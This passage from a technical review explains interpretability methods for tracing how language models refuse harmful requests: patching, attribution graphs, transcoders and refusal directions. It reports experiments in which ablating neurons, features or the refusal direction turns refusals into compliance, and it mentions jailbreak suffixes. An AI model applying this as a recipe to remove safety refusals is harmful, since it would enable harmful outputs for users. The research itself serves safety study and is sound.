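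The first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons eventually confirmed. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. The final sets averaged 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Ablating a whole set lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same sources.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the ablation removed the decision to refuse or only the usual wording. They measured the drop in refusals, as judged by an AI that read the whole reply, and divided it by the drop in stock refusal phrases. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across models. At the low end, the ablation mostly removed the stock phrases rather than the refusals. A component can therefore score well on a first-token measure because it controls how the model words its refusals.

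### Single paths and quicker estimates

An ordinary patch can affect every later component. In path patching, the researcher lets the changed activation reach only one of them and gives the others their original input. This can show whether a head that responds to harmful prompts contributes to the refusal directly, through a later head, or both.

Patching is also slow, because each component needs its own run for each pair of prompts. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, so testing them all on 100 pairs in one direction would take more than 115,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects with a gradient instead:

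change in LD ≈ g · (a_harmful − a_harmless)

Here a is the activation in each run, and g is the gradient of the logit difference in the harmless run. The formula resembles the attribution score for SAE features, but it uses the difference in activation between two runs instead of a value from one. Cirillo and colleagues explain that attribution patching needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

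The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes in a straight line as a head's output changes. Suppose that output is a single number, 1 on the harmless prompt and 4 on the harmful one, and that the logit difference initially rises by 0.5 for each unit. The estimated change is 1.5, a quarter of the gap in the earlier example. If later layers respond much more steeply once the head's output passes 2, the real change could be 3, or half the gap. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the estimate can even have the wrong sign. They used it to choose attention heads and then actually patched those heads. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) likewise recommends the estimate for exploring and narrowing down hypotheses, and doesn't claim it is strictly better than patching.

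### What a pair of prompts can reveal

Patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts in the bomb and model pair ask for instructions, so patching would miss a component that recognises requests for instructions, even if the refusal depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using prompts with small differences to explore what each component tracks, and a broad set of prompts to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

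Swapping one word changes the wording of the request as well as whether it is harmful. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that fires on "bomb" even inside a username. Its activation would differ between these prompts, and if it influenced the refusal at all, patching would detect that influence. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of the harm, a study also needs pairs in which both prompts contain the dangerous word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request for the history of bomb disposal.

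Instead of using a second prompt, some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words and found that the two methods led to different conclusions. When GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, recalled facts, the peak importance of the middle MLP layers appeared two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. In the task with John and Mary, the methods picked out different heads. With noise, two of the measures also made a head that normally helps appear to work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's usual mechanisms by giving its layers inputs unlike any they normally process, and they recommend replacing words.

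### From detecting harm to refusing

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, applied the method to refusals in six open chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They first identified two kinds of attention head, using 51 pairs of prompts that differed by a single word.

Detection heads respond to the harmful word. A head's attention is the weight it gives to each earlier token when it gathers information, and the researchers scored each head by

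attention to the changed word in the harmful prompt − attention to it in the harmless prompt

measured from the last token of the prompt and averaged over the pairs. Refusal heads act while the model writes its reply. Chu and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the difference between the model's activations during refusals and during helpful answers, then chose the heads whose output pointed most strongly along it.

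High scores on these two measures don't show that detection heads influence refusal heads. Some earlier component might activate both separately.

Chu and colleagues tested this by swapping only the detection heads' output between the two runs. They left everything before it unchanged, and measured how much the refusal heads contributed to the refusal direction. If an earlier component drove both kinds of head and nothing passed between them, the refusal heads would not react to the swap. In five of the six models, they reacted in both directions. The figures give the share of the gap between the harmful and harmless runs that the swap accounted for:

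| Model | Harmless output copied into harmful run | Harmful output copied into harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

This is good evidence that detection heads influence refusal heads. A shared cause can't be the whole explanation, though it may account for part of the gap. In the five models, replacing the detection heads' output in the harmful run left at least 65% of the gap in place. The effect was larger in the other direction, as would be expected if these models have several partly redundant routes, so that one route can start a refusal signal but its loss doesn't end it. The signal may also pass through MLP neurons before it reaches the refusal heads. When Chu and colleagues zeroed neurons that push towards refusal,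 the refusal heads' contribution fell further than when they zeroed detection heads.

In LLaMA-3-8B, the swap had almost no effect on the harmful run. The gap was also much smaller in this model, and Chu and colleagues suggest that the pathway is more diffuse or partly bypassed. Still, the detection heads affect the model's replies. When the researchers doubled the heads' output, the share of safe replies to harmful requests with an automatically generated jailbreak suffix rose from 72% to 97%.

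Some evidence suggests that the detection heads respond to more than alarming words. Chu and colleagues tested three of the models on harmless prompts written to look harmful, and the heads pushed towards refusal between a quarter and about a third as strongly as they did on harmful prompts. The push was weaker still on difficult maths problems, so the heads aren't simply reacting to hard questions. But the harmful and harmless prompts were not matched pairs, so their wording differed in other ways too.

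The swap measured a signal inside the model, not whether the model's replies changed from refusals to answers. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) examined that separately.

### A small trigger and many amplifiers

Frank studied refusals of harmful requests and of politically censored topics in three models: Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a harmless one and had the model write a short reply to the harmless prompt. Frank then measured how much less likely the model was to give that same reply to the sensitive prompt, and swapped one attention head's activation at a time to see how much of the drop each head explained.

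In each model, the head with the strongest combined result in the two directions was in a middle layer. Frank calls this head a gate. To test whether later heads depend on the gate, Frank zeroed it and measured the change in how strongly those heads favoured a refusal.

| Model | Gap closed by harmless activation in sensitive run | Gap produced by sensitive activation in harmless run | Later heads that weakened without the gate |
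|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These percentages are much smaller than those in Chu and colleagues' study, but each comes from a single head and concerns the model's whole reply. The order of events is similar. In Qwen3-8B, the gate attends to the sensitive word, and later heads that mostly attend to formatting strengthen the signal. In all three models, one of the later heads pushed harder towards refusal after Frank removed the gate. This fits a backup role, though it could have other explanations.

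The gate in Qwen3-8B influences refusal mostly through later heads, so a search only for heads that write directly towards a refusal would probably have missed it. It ranked 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads by direct effect. Frank tested swaps on only ten heads in that model, chosen by earlier screening, and may have missed other gates for a similar reason.

The gate also had little effect on the replies. In Phi-4-mini, human raters who didn't know which intervention produced each reply counted 33 refusals out of 33 without intervention and 32 out of 33 without the gate. When Frank instead intervened on a group of ten heads across several layers, the count fell to 8. In Gemma-2-2B, even intervening on all the selected heads only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29. A component can clearly influence the refusal signal without changing whether the model refuses.

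### How training moves the important parts

Both of these studies focus on attention heads, which may not be the components that contribute most to refusal. Nguyen and colleagues patched MLP layers as well as heads in the models they had trained by different methods. They copied activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones and scored the result, with 0 meaning no change and 1 meaning a complete switch to the harmless response. A negative score means that the component was suppressing refusal.

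After plain supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect of any component. It suppressed refusal, with a score of −0.33. After training with written reasoning about safety, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect, with a score of 0.90. Preference optimisation spread the effect over several MLPs. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs had the largest effects under all three training methods, so a search limited to attention heads would have found only minor contributors.

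A map of the components that cause refusal in one version of a model may therefore be wrong for another version. Some maps are also less reliable than others. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the component rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93 for Gemma-2-9B with reasoning training, but only 0.39 for the same model with preference optimisation.

In Gemma-2-9B, after supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation, every component tested scored between 0.24 and 0.47. Any five of these scores add up to more than the whole gap, so they can't be separate shares of it. An early component's score includes its effects through later ones, and some components may be able to substitute for others.

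### Changing two components together

Because of this overlap, a score measured for one component may not hold once another has changed. Suppose that replacing a refusal head's output lowers the logit difference by 1. If the detection heads' output has already changed, the same replacement might lower it by only 0.2. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't detect such an interaction. Their remedy is to patch both. With A and B as the original outputs of an earlier and a later head, and A′ and B′ as the replacements, the test is

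interaction = [LD(A′, B) − LD(A′, B′)] − [LD(A, B) − LD(A, B′)]

In the example, this is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. An ordinary patch of the earlier head would let the later head recompute its output, so the researcher has to hold the later head at B in one run and at B′ in another.

Kadu and colleagues tested this on the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small. Changing an earlier head altered the effect of a later name-copying head by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, so the single-head score remained a good guide here. They treat the result as exploratory, and it comes from a grammatical task in a small model, so refusal circuits with backup components could easily behave differently. They separately warn that patching only part of an activation can act through a normally dormant pathway.

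### Controls

Almost any change to a model shifts its output a little, so a patching study needs to compare its chosen components with random ones. In a small check on 20 pairs, Frank found that zeroing the gate in Qwen3-8B weakened later heads by 10.5% on average, while zeroing random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9%. The most disruptive random head weakened them by 7.7%, which makes the gate's larger effect less impressive. Chu and colleagues made this comparison with random heads when they zeroed detection heads, but not when they swapped the detection heads' outputs.

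Testing more neurons also produces more false positives. If a researcher checks 2,000 neurons that have no effect and accepts any result with a one-in-twenty chance of arising by luck, about 100 will pass. Li and colleagues compared each candidate with 300 control neurons and applied a statistical correction for the number of candidates.

Another control is to shuffle the donors, the prompts that supply the copied activations. Copying from one harmless prompt into another should not cause a refusal. If it does, the copying itself is probably disturbing the model. If copying from an unrelated harmful prompt, such as a request about fraud, makes the model refuse a harmless question about chemistry, the activation probably carries a general signal of harm and not just the word that changed.

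The final measurements should also use prompts that weren't used to choose the components, preferably from a different source. In Gemma-4-31B, ablating the neurons that Li and colleagues had found lowered refusals by 17.5 points on held-out requests from the original datasets, but by only 2 points on requests from another dataset.

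## How does circuit tracing follow a harmful request to the refusal?

Activation patching can show that an attention head or MLP layer helps cause a refusal, but not what that component responds to. SAE features come with labels, but a list of the active ones doesn't show how they influence one another. Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, a map of labelled features with a number for how much each one influences the others and the output. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token.

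Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In a companion study, Lindsey and colleagues used it to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some of its refusals.

### Replacing the MLP layers

MLP layers make tracing difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of one feature on the next therefore depends on what else is active in the layer between them. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer. Like an SAE, it uses a small number of active features, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activation it receives.

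Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The value of feature i is

a_i = JumpReLU(e_i · x)

where x is the residual stream at the feature's layer and e_i holds its encoder weights. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what every feature at that layer or an earlier one writes there:

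ŷ(ℓ) = a_1 d_1(ℓ) + a_2 d_2(ℓ) + …

Training minimises the squared gap between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. In one test, the prompt was an analogy between capital cities and their countries. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model passes the information along step by step.

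The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model. When they replaced all the MLP layers with the best of these, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or easily.

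### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

The substitute model picks a different word from the original half the time, which makes it a poor guide to why the original refused a request. The researchers therefore correct the substitute in two ways for each prompt they study.

Circuit tracing first corrects the transcoder's errors. At every layer and token, it adds the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one as a fixed amount. This amount appears in the graph as an error node, which can influence later features but has no label or inputs.

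They also freeze attention patterns, meaning how much weight each head gives to each earlier token, at their values from the original run. They do the same with the numbers that the model divides its activations by to keep them at a steady scale. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended where it did.

After these corrections, the substitute has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match by adding back any difference between the two, so it isn't evidence that they work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

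### How much one feature influences another

With everything between the features now linear, the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is the source's value times a weight:

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

The weight measures how well the signal that s writes, once the residual stream and the frozen attention heads have carried it to t, matches what t reads. In symbols,

w(s → t) = Σ d_s(ℓ) · J(ℓ) e_t

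The sum runs over the layers where s can write before t reads. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how the frozen model carries a small change from the source's token and layer ℓ to the target's token and layer. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, though part of that value may come from error nodes.

A small example graph has three features: D for the danger of mixing two chemicals, H for harmful requests and R for refusal. Each feature keeps its value only if the value exceeds 1.

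| From | To | Source value × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "bleach" | D | | 0.6 |
| the word "ammonia" | D | | 0.6 |
| D | H | 1.2 × 1.5 | 1.8 |
| error node | H | | 0.2 |
| H | R | 2.0 × 1.2 | 2.4 |
| D | R | 1.2 × 0.5 | 0.6 |

D has a value of 1.2, H has 2.0 and R has 3.0. R raises the score of "I", the first word of the refusal. If the prompt mentions only one of the chemicals, D receives 0.6 and stays off. H then receives 0.2 from the error node and stays off too, so R receives nothing and the graph predicts no refusal.

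### Pruning, grouping and testing

Real graphs are far too large to read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and discard the weak ones. They take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They then multiply the edges along every path to the output and add up the paths. If A is the table of rescaled edges, this amounts to

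B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers paths of one step, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on.

In the tiny graph, H gets 90% of its input from D and 10% from the error node. R gets 20% of its input from D and 80% from H. If R is the only input to "I", D's influence on the refusal is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. The error node's influence is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the graph doesn't explain about 8% of this refusal.

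The default pruning in *Circuit Tracing* typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For a prompt about an acronym, it left 55 nodes, while lighter pruning left 236.

Researchers then read the texts that activate the remaining features and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". They do this by hand because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried could produce all the groupings they needed. Researchers could therefore see the roles they hope to find. As a partial safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention.

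The graph describes the substitute, so what it shows about the original model is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for many pairs of features, the influence in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72.

Some of that agreement can be automatic. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, apart from the change itself. Features before that layer must then respond as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the text the model writes.

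### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

To see why Claude 3.5 Haiku won't advertise bleach and ammonia together, a mixture that gives off toxic chloramine gas, Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first word, "I". They found these groups of features:

- **Words in the prompt:** features for "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia".
- **Danger:** features for the dangers of mixing bleach with ammonia, or with related household products such as vinegar.
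- **Conversation:** features that respond to a human's request and to the assistant's turn to reply.
- **Refusal chain:** "harmful request" features, which feed "the assistant should refuse" features, which feed features that promote "I" at the start of a refusal. The boundaries between these are fuzzy.
- **Warning:** features for an assistant that warns a user about a danger.

The words in the request activate the danger features, which activate both the refusal chain and the warning features. However, the conversation and refusal features suppress the warning features through negative edges. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that heavy training towards a stock refusal caused this suppression, and that a warning would otherwise have been an appropriate reply.

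They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model and had it write its most likely reply.

| Group suppressed | Effect on other features | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Refusal chain and warning features weaken | Writes the advertisement, but adds a warning later |
| Harmful request | Danger features remain active | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Conversation | Refusal chain weakens and no longer holds back the warning features | Opens with a warning |

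The model wrote the advertisement when the researchers suppressed the danger features, but wrote about the danger when they suppressed the harmful-request features instead. The results should have been the same if the danger features affected the reply only through the harmful-request features. So the model's information about the gas reaches the reply by at least two routes, and only one of them ends in a refusal. The late warning in the first case appeared because the researchers suppressed the danger features on the prompt but not on the reply, where the model had by then written "bleach" and "ammonia".

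This is stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the replies come from the original model and each change makes sense. But the evidence comes from one prompt, with one reply per intervention. The researchers also set the features to negative multiples of their usual values, which goes further than switching them off, so the results may exaggerate how much the refusal normally depends on each group.

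### What a keyword match would miss

The request mentions bleach and ammonia, both ordinary cleaning products, but not gas, poison or harm. To refuse for the right reason, the model has to supply a fact that is not in the prompt: the two products are dangerous together. A filter for either product's name would block harmless advertisements, and a filter for words such as "toxic" would miss this request.

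Two findings count against the simpler explanation that the model has learned to refuse whenever "bleach" and "ammonia" appear together. A model following that rule would also write the two separate advertisements and refuse the combined one. But the danger features also respond to text about other products, so they don't just detect this pair of words. And when the researchers suppressed these features, the model complied even though both words were still in the prompt.

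The graph doesn't show how the model would treat a harmless request about the same danger. A question about why one should never mix bleach and ammonia would presumably activate the danger features too, but the model should answer it. Checking whether the harmful-request features stay inactive would require a second graph for that question.

A more direct request, such as asking Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb, produces a more direct graph. Features for "make" and "bomb" together activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, and then the general harmful-request and refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues used this graph as the baseline for their study of a jailbreak.

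Refusals that open with the same word can also have different causes. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, an invented name, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. The graph for the opening "I" of that reply ran through features for unfamiliar names and "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default in any conversation. In a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people suppressed the "can't answer" features. Counting refusals alone would not distinguish the Batkin reply from the one about bleach.

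Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. A later graph on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, traced a refusal of a request about bombs but showed no sign that the word that made the request dangerous had influenced the result. A "bomb" feature did promote several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on a question about how to detect a bomb, which the model answered, so it can't explain the refusal by itself.

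### A map that doesn't depend on one prompt

Researchers can check whether refusals generally follow the same route by looking at the transcoder's weights. Part of the weight between two features, s and t, is the same on every prompt. This fixed part, V, measures how well what s writes directly into the residual stream matches what t reads.

On their own, these fixed weights are misleading. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, two features can have a large weight between them and never be active together, in which case the weight has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore scale it by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

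global weight(s → t) = V × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t)

The averages cover a large body of text. If V is 2 but the features never fire together, the global weight is 0. If V is 0.1 but s has an average value of 30 where t is active, the global weight is 3. The second case illustrates a known weakness. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with tiny fixed weights had large global weights, because the global weight depends so heavily on which features fire together. It also handles inhibition poorly and leaves out influence that passes through attention heads.

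Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku and followed the global weights in both directions. Upstream they found features for particular harms, such as assassination, blackmail and criminals, many of which are not specific to conversations with an assistant. Downstream, deeper in the model, they found refusal features. The overall pattern is

features for specific harms → general "harmful request" features → refusal features

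As a check, they built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals, and ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these features also had strong global connections to one another.

The check has some value because the graphs include the effects of attention, which the global weights leave out. But the two analyses are not fully independent, because features that are influential on refused prompts tend to fire together, which raises the global weights between them.

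The directions that these features write fall loosely into several groups with different meanings. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Arditi and colleagues' finding that adding or removing one direction can control refusal, because many features could each contribute along a shared direction.

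### Where the model learns to refuse

The harmful-request features are active mostly in conversations, and transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. Both results fit Lindsey and colleagues' hypothesis that fine-tuning combines concepts of harm learned in pretraining into a trigger for refusal.

The transcoder result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a transcoder, like an SAE, may have no feature for something rare in its training text. Pretraining data contains few conversations in which an assistant refuses something, so a transcoder trained on it would have few refusal features even if the model had a fully developed refusal mechanism. The global map is also limited, because it describes the finished model and can't show the order in which the parts developed.

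Comparing models before and after fine-tuning is a more direct test. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) did this without transcoders in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the output of each attention or MLP layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes already worked on the base models and were not systematically better on the fine-tuned ones.

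They also measured how much each layer's output raised the scores of words typical of refusals relative to words typical of compliance, and how much larger this effect was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. After training, the total for MLP layers rose in all 18 pairs, and the total for attention layers rose in 12. The MLPs' contribution also shifted towards later layers. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive contribution before training and 64% after.

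The researchers used a chat format for the trained models but measured the base models at the last token of their input, so the format might explain some of the difference. They checked six pairs by giving both models the same input and measuring them at the same position, and the MLPs' contribution still rose in all six.

These findings fit the idea that knowledge of harm comes first and refusal later. They don't show whether fine-tuning connects the existing harm features to refusal, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, or builds a new detector and leaves the old features unused. The scores measure only how strongly a layer directly pushes towards refusal words, so they would probably miss an early feature that works through later ones, as D mostly does in the tiny graph.

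### Open tools

Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder features in a running model, but they can trace circuits in open models. Anthropic has released an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed as research fellows at the company. It works only with models that already have trained transcoders. The library computes the graph's edges for a prompt, displays the graph in a browser, and lets the user set features to chosen values to test the graph's predictions. It is also integrated with Neuronpedia, where people can explore graphs through a simpler interface (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit-Tracer*).

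Much of the work with open models uses per-layer transcoders instead of cross-layer ones. This makes the formula for an edge simpler, because each source feature writes at only one layer and no sum over layers is needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a set of per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. But per-layer transcoders tend to leave more unexplained. On one prompt about a telephone patent, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with per-layer ones. The rest came from error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for working with cross-layer transcoders at larger scale.

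Interpreting attribution graphs still takes a lot of human work. The vision-language study relied on experts to derive the final circuits from them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically and reduce the work of labelling the groups.

### Refusal in open-weight models

These tools have so far produced evidence about individual refusal features more often than complete graphs of refusals. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* used per-layer transcoders in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For each model, the study selected 50 features that were consistently more active on refused harmful prompts than on benign ones. It then set one feature at a time to zero while the model replied to prompts it had previously refused. Depending on the model, zeroing turned a statistically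 significant share of refusals into compliance for between 78% and 100% of the features. Zeroing the most influential feature turned refusal into compliance in 82.5% of trials.

This effect is surprisingly large for one feature, given that Luo and colleagues found no single SAE feature that acted as a switch for refusal. The different models and feature sets may explain some of the difference. The 82.5% is also the highest of about 250 results. Each feature's score counts only prompts on which the feature was active, so a feature could score highly and still be irrelevant to most refusals.

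*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tracked seven refusal-linked transcoder features in layers 18 to 24 of a Gemma 2 chat model. The features were almost inactive while the model continued a harmful text. When the researchers inserted the markers that open the assistant's turn, the features became strongly active and the model switched to a refusal. This example covers only one prompt, but it resembles the bleach and ammonia case, where the refusal weakened without the features that represent a conversation with an assistant. In both models, refusal seems to depend on both the content of the request and the cue that it is the assistant's turn to speak.

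*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models respond when people tell them about suicidal thoughts. These people are usually expressing distress, not asking for dangerous help, and a refusal can harm them. The researchers computed a refusal direction from unrelated harmful and harmless requests, then removed it from two models. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals of messages about suicidal thoughts fell from between 20% and 31%, depending on the dataset, to less than 1%. The mechanism that refuses harmful requests therefore seems to contribute to these refusals too. But after the removal, an AI judge flagged more replies as risky in five of six comparisons.

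The study also used *circuit-tracer* on 20 replies that failed to respond properly to a person's distress. These replies came from three smaller models because the chat models in the main experiments lacked open weights or compatible transcoders. The researchers traced ten distinctive words in each reply and merged the graphs. In Gemma-2-2B, features related to distress fed into a cluster for hedging and negation. In Llama-3.2-1B, cues about suicide led through features for depression to an apology and the formatting of a forum post.

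Goel and colleagues call these graphs descriptive and don't claim that they show causes. The third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had no transcoders, so the team analysed its replies using Qwen3-1.7B and that model's transcoders. The resulting graph shows how Qwen3-1.7B processes the text, which may not be how Qwen2.5-1.5B produced it.

Researchers can also trace a refusal without transcoders, by treating whole attention and MLP outputs as the nodes. They lose the readable labels but can look for one circuit that works across many prompts. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, did this in Qwen2.5-7B. They ran the model normally and with its refusal direction removed, and used gradients to estimate which connections between components account for the difference. Of about 261,000 candidate connections before layer 15, they kept the 3,000 with the highest scores,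 and tested them on 64 new harmful prompts:

| Condition | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction removed | 6.3% |
| Only the 3,000 connections keep their normal values | 95.3% |
| Only the 3,000 connections lose their normal values | 20.3% |

About 1% of the connections were therefore enough to preserve the refusals, and most refusals disappeared without them. In a separate measurement at the end of the prompt, disabling these connections sharply lowered the model's tendency to begin a refusal, while disabling random sets of connections hardly changed it. Restoring only the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15 reversed 94% of that drop.

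This seems to suggest a simpler mechanism than the several groups of refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that traced upstream SAE features that activate a refusal direction, so many features could feed one direction. But Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found their circuit by removing that direction, so their search favoured connections that work through it. They don't claim that all refusal is one-dimensional.

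## Does the model recognise harm separately from deciding to refuse?

If a model uses the same internal signal to represent harm and to refuse, researchers can check both by measuring that signal. If it uses separate signals, measuring only the refusal signal would miss cases where the model represents a request as harmful but complies, or refuses a request it doesn't represent as harmful.

The separate detection and refusal heads in open models and the chain of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku both suggest that models first recognise harm and then decide to refuse. But much of the research on refusal relies on a single direction in the model's activations, and researchers disagree about what that direction represents.

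### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

at every layer, for each of the tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction. For each model, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on separate prompts while changing little else.

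They then tested r by removing it and by adding it. Removing it means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along r, so that later layers can't use it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they refused far fewer once r was removed. When r was added instead, they began to refuse harmless instructions, including the question about yoga.

The size of the effect varied. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, removing the direction raised the rate of harmful replies from 8.5% to 78.0% in Qwen 72B. In Llama-2 70B, the rate rose from 0.0% to only 4.4% with the model's default safety instructions, but reached 62.9% without them. Something besides the direction can evidently keep that model from complying. Removing the direction did little damage to general performance. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU without it and 79.9% with it.

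### What the averages mix together

The models in this experiment refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones. The difference between the averages therefore contains both harm and refusal, if the models represent them separately.

Suppose an activation holds harm and refusal as two separate numbers, each 0 or 1, and a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones. If a researcher sorts the requests by harmfulness, the averages of the two groups differ by 1 in harm and 0.93 in refusal. If the researcher sorts them by whether the model refused, the averages differ by 0.93 in harm and 1 in refusal. Each difference gives a direction roughly halfway between harm and refusal, so changing how the requests are sorted barely helps to separate the two. Researchers use both kinds of sorting and call both results a refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses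 Refusal* (2026), for example, compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't.

Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does, and allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Anthropic's researchers later thought their interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku were consistent with a direction that controls refusal, but they leaned towards the view that the published directions may represent harm in general more than refusal by the assistant. Their other explanation was that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in earlier studies, and so may require changes further upstream.

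These positions predict different results:

| What the published direction represents | Adding it to a harmless request | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and refusal as one signal | The model refuses and also judges the request harmful | Refusals and the judgement of harm both disappear |
| Harm, which then causes refusal | The model judges the request harmful and therefore refuses | Refusals for other reasons, such as missing information, remain |
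| Refusal, with harm represented elsewhere | The model refuses but still judges the request harmless | All refusals disappear, but the judgement of harm remains |

Another test uses requests that the model handles wrongly. If harm and refusal are one signal, a harmful request that the model accepts should look harmless throughout the activations.

### Reading the two signals at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, all plainly worded and without jailbreaks. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds. At each position, they computed one average for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones, then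 checked which average each accepted harmful request and refused harmless one was closer to.

| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

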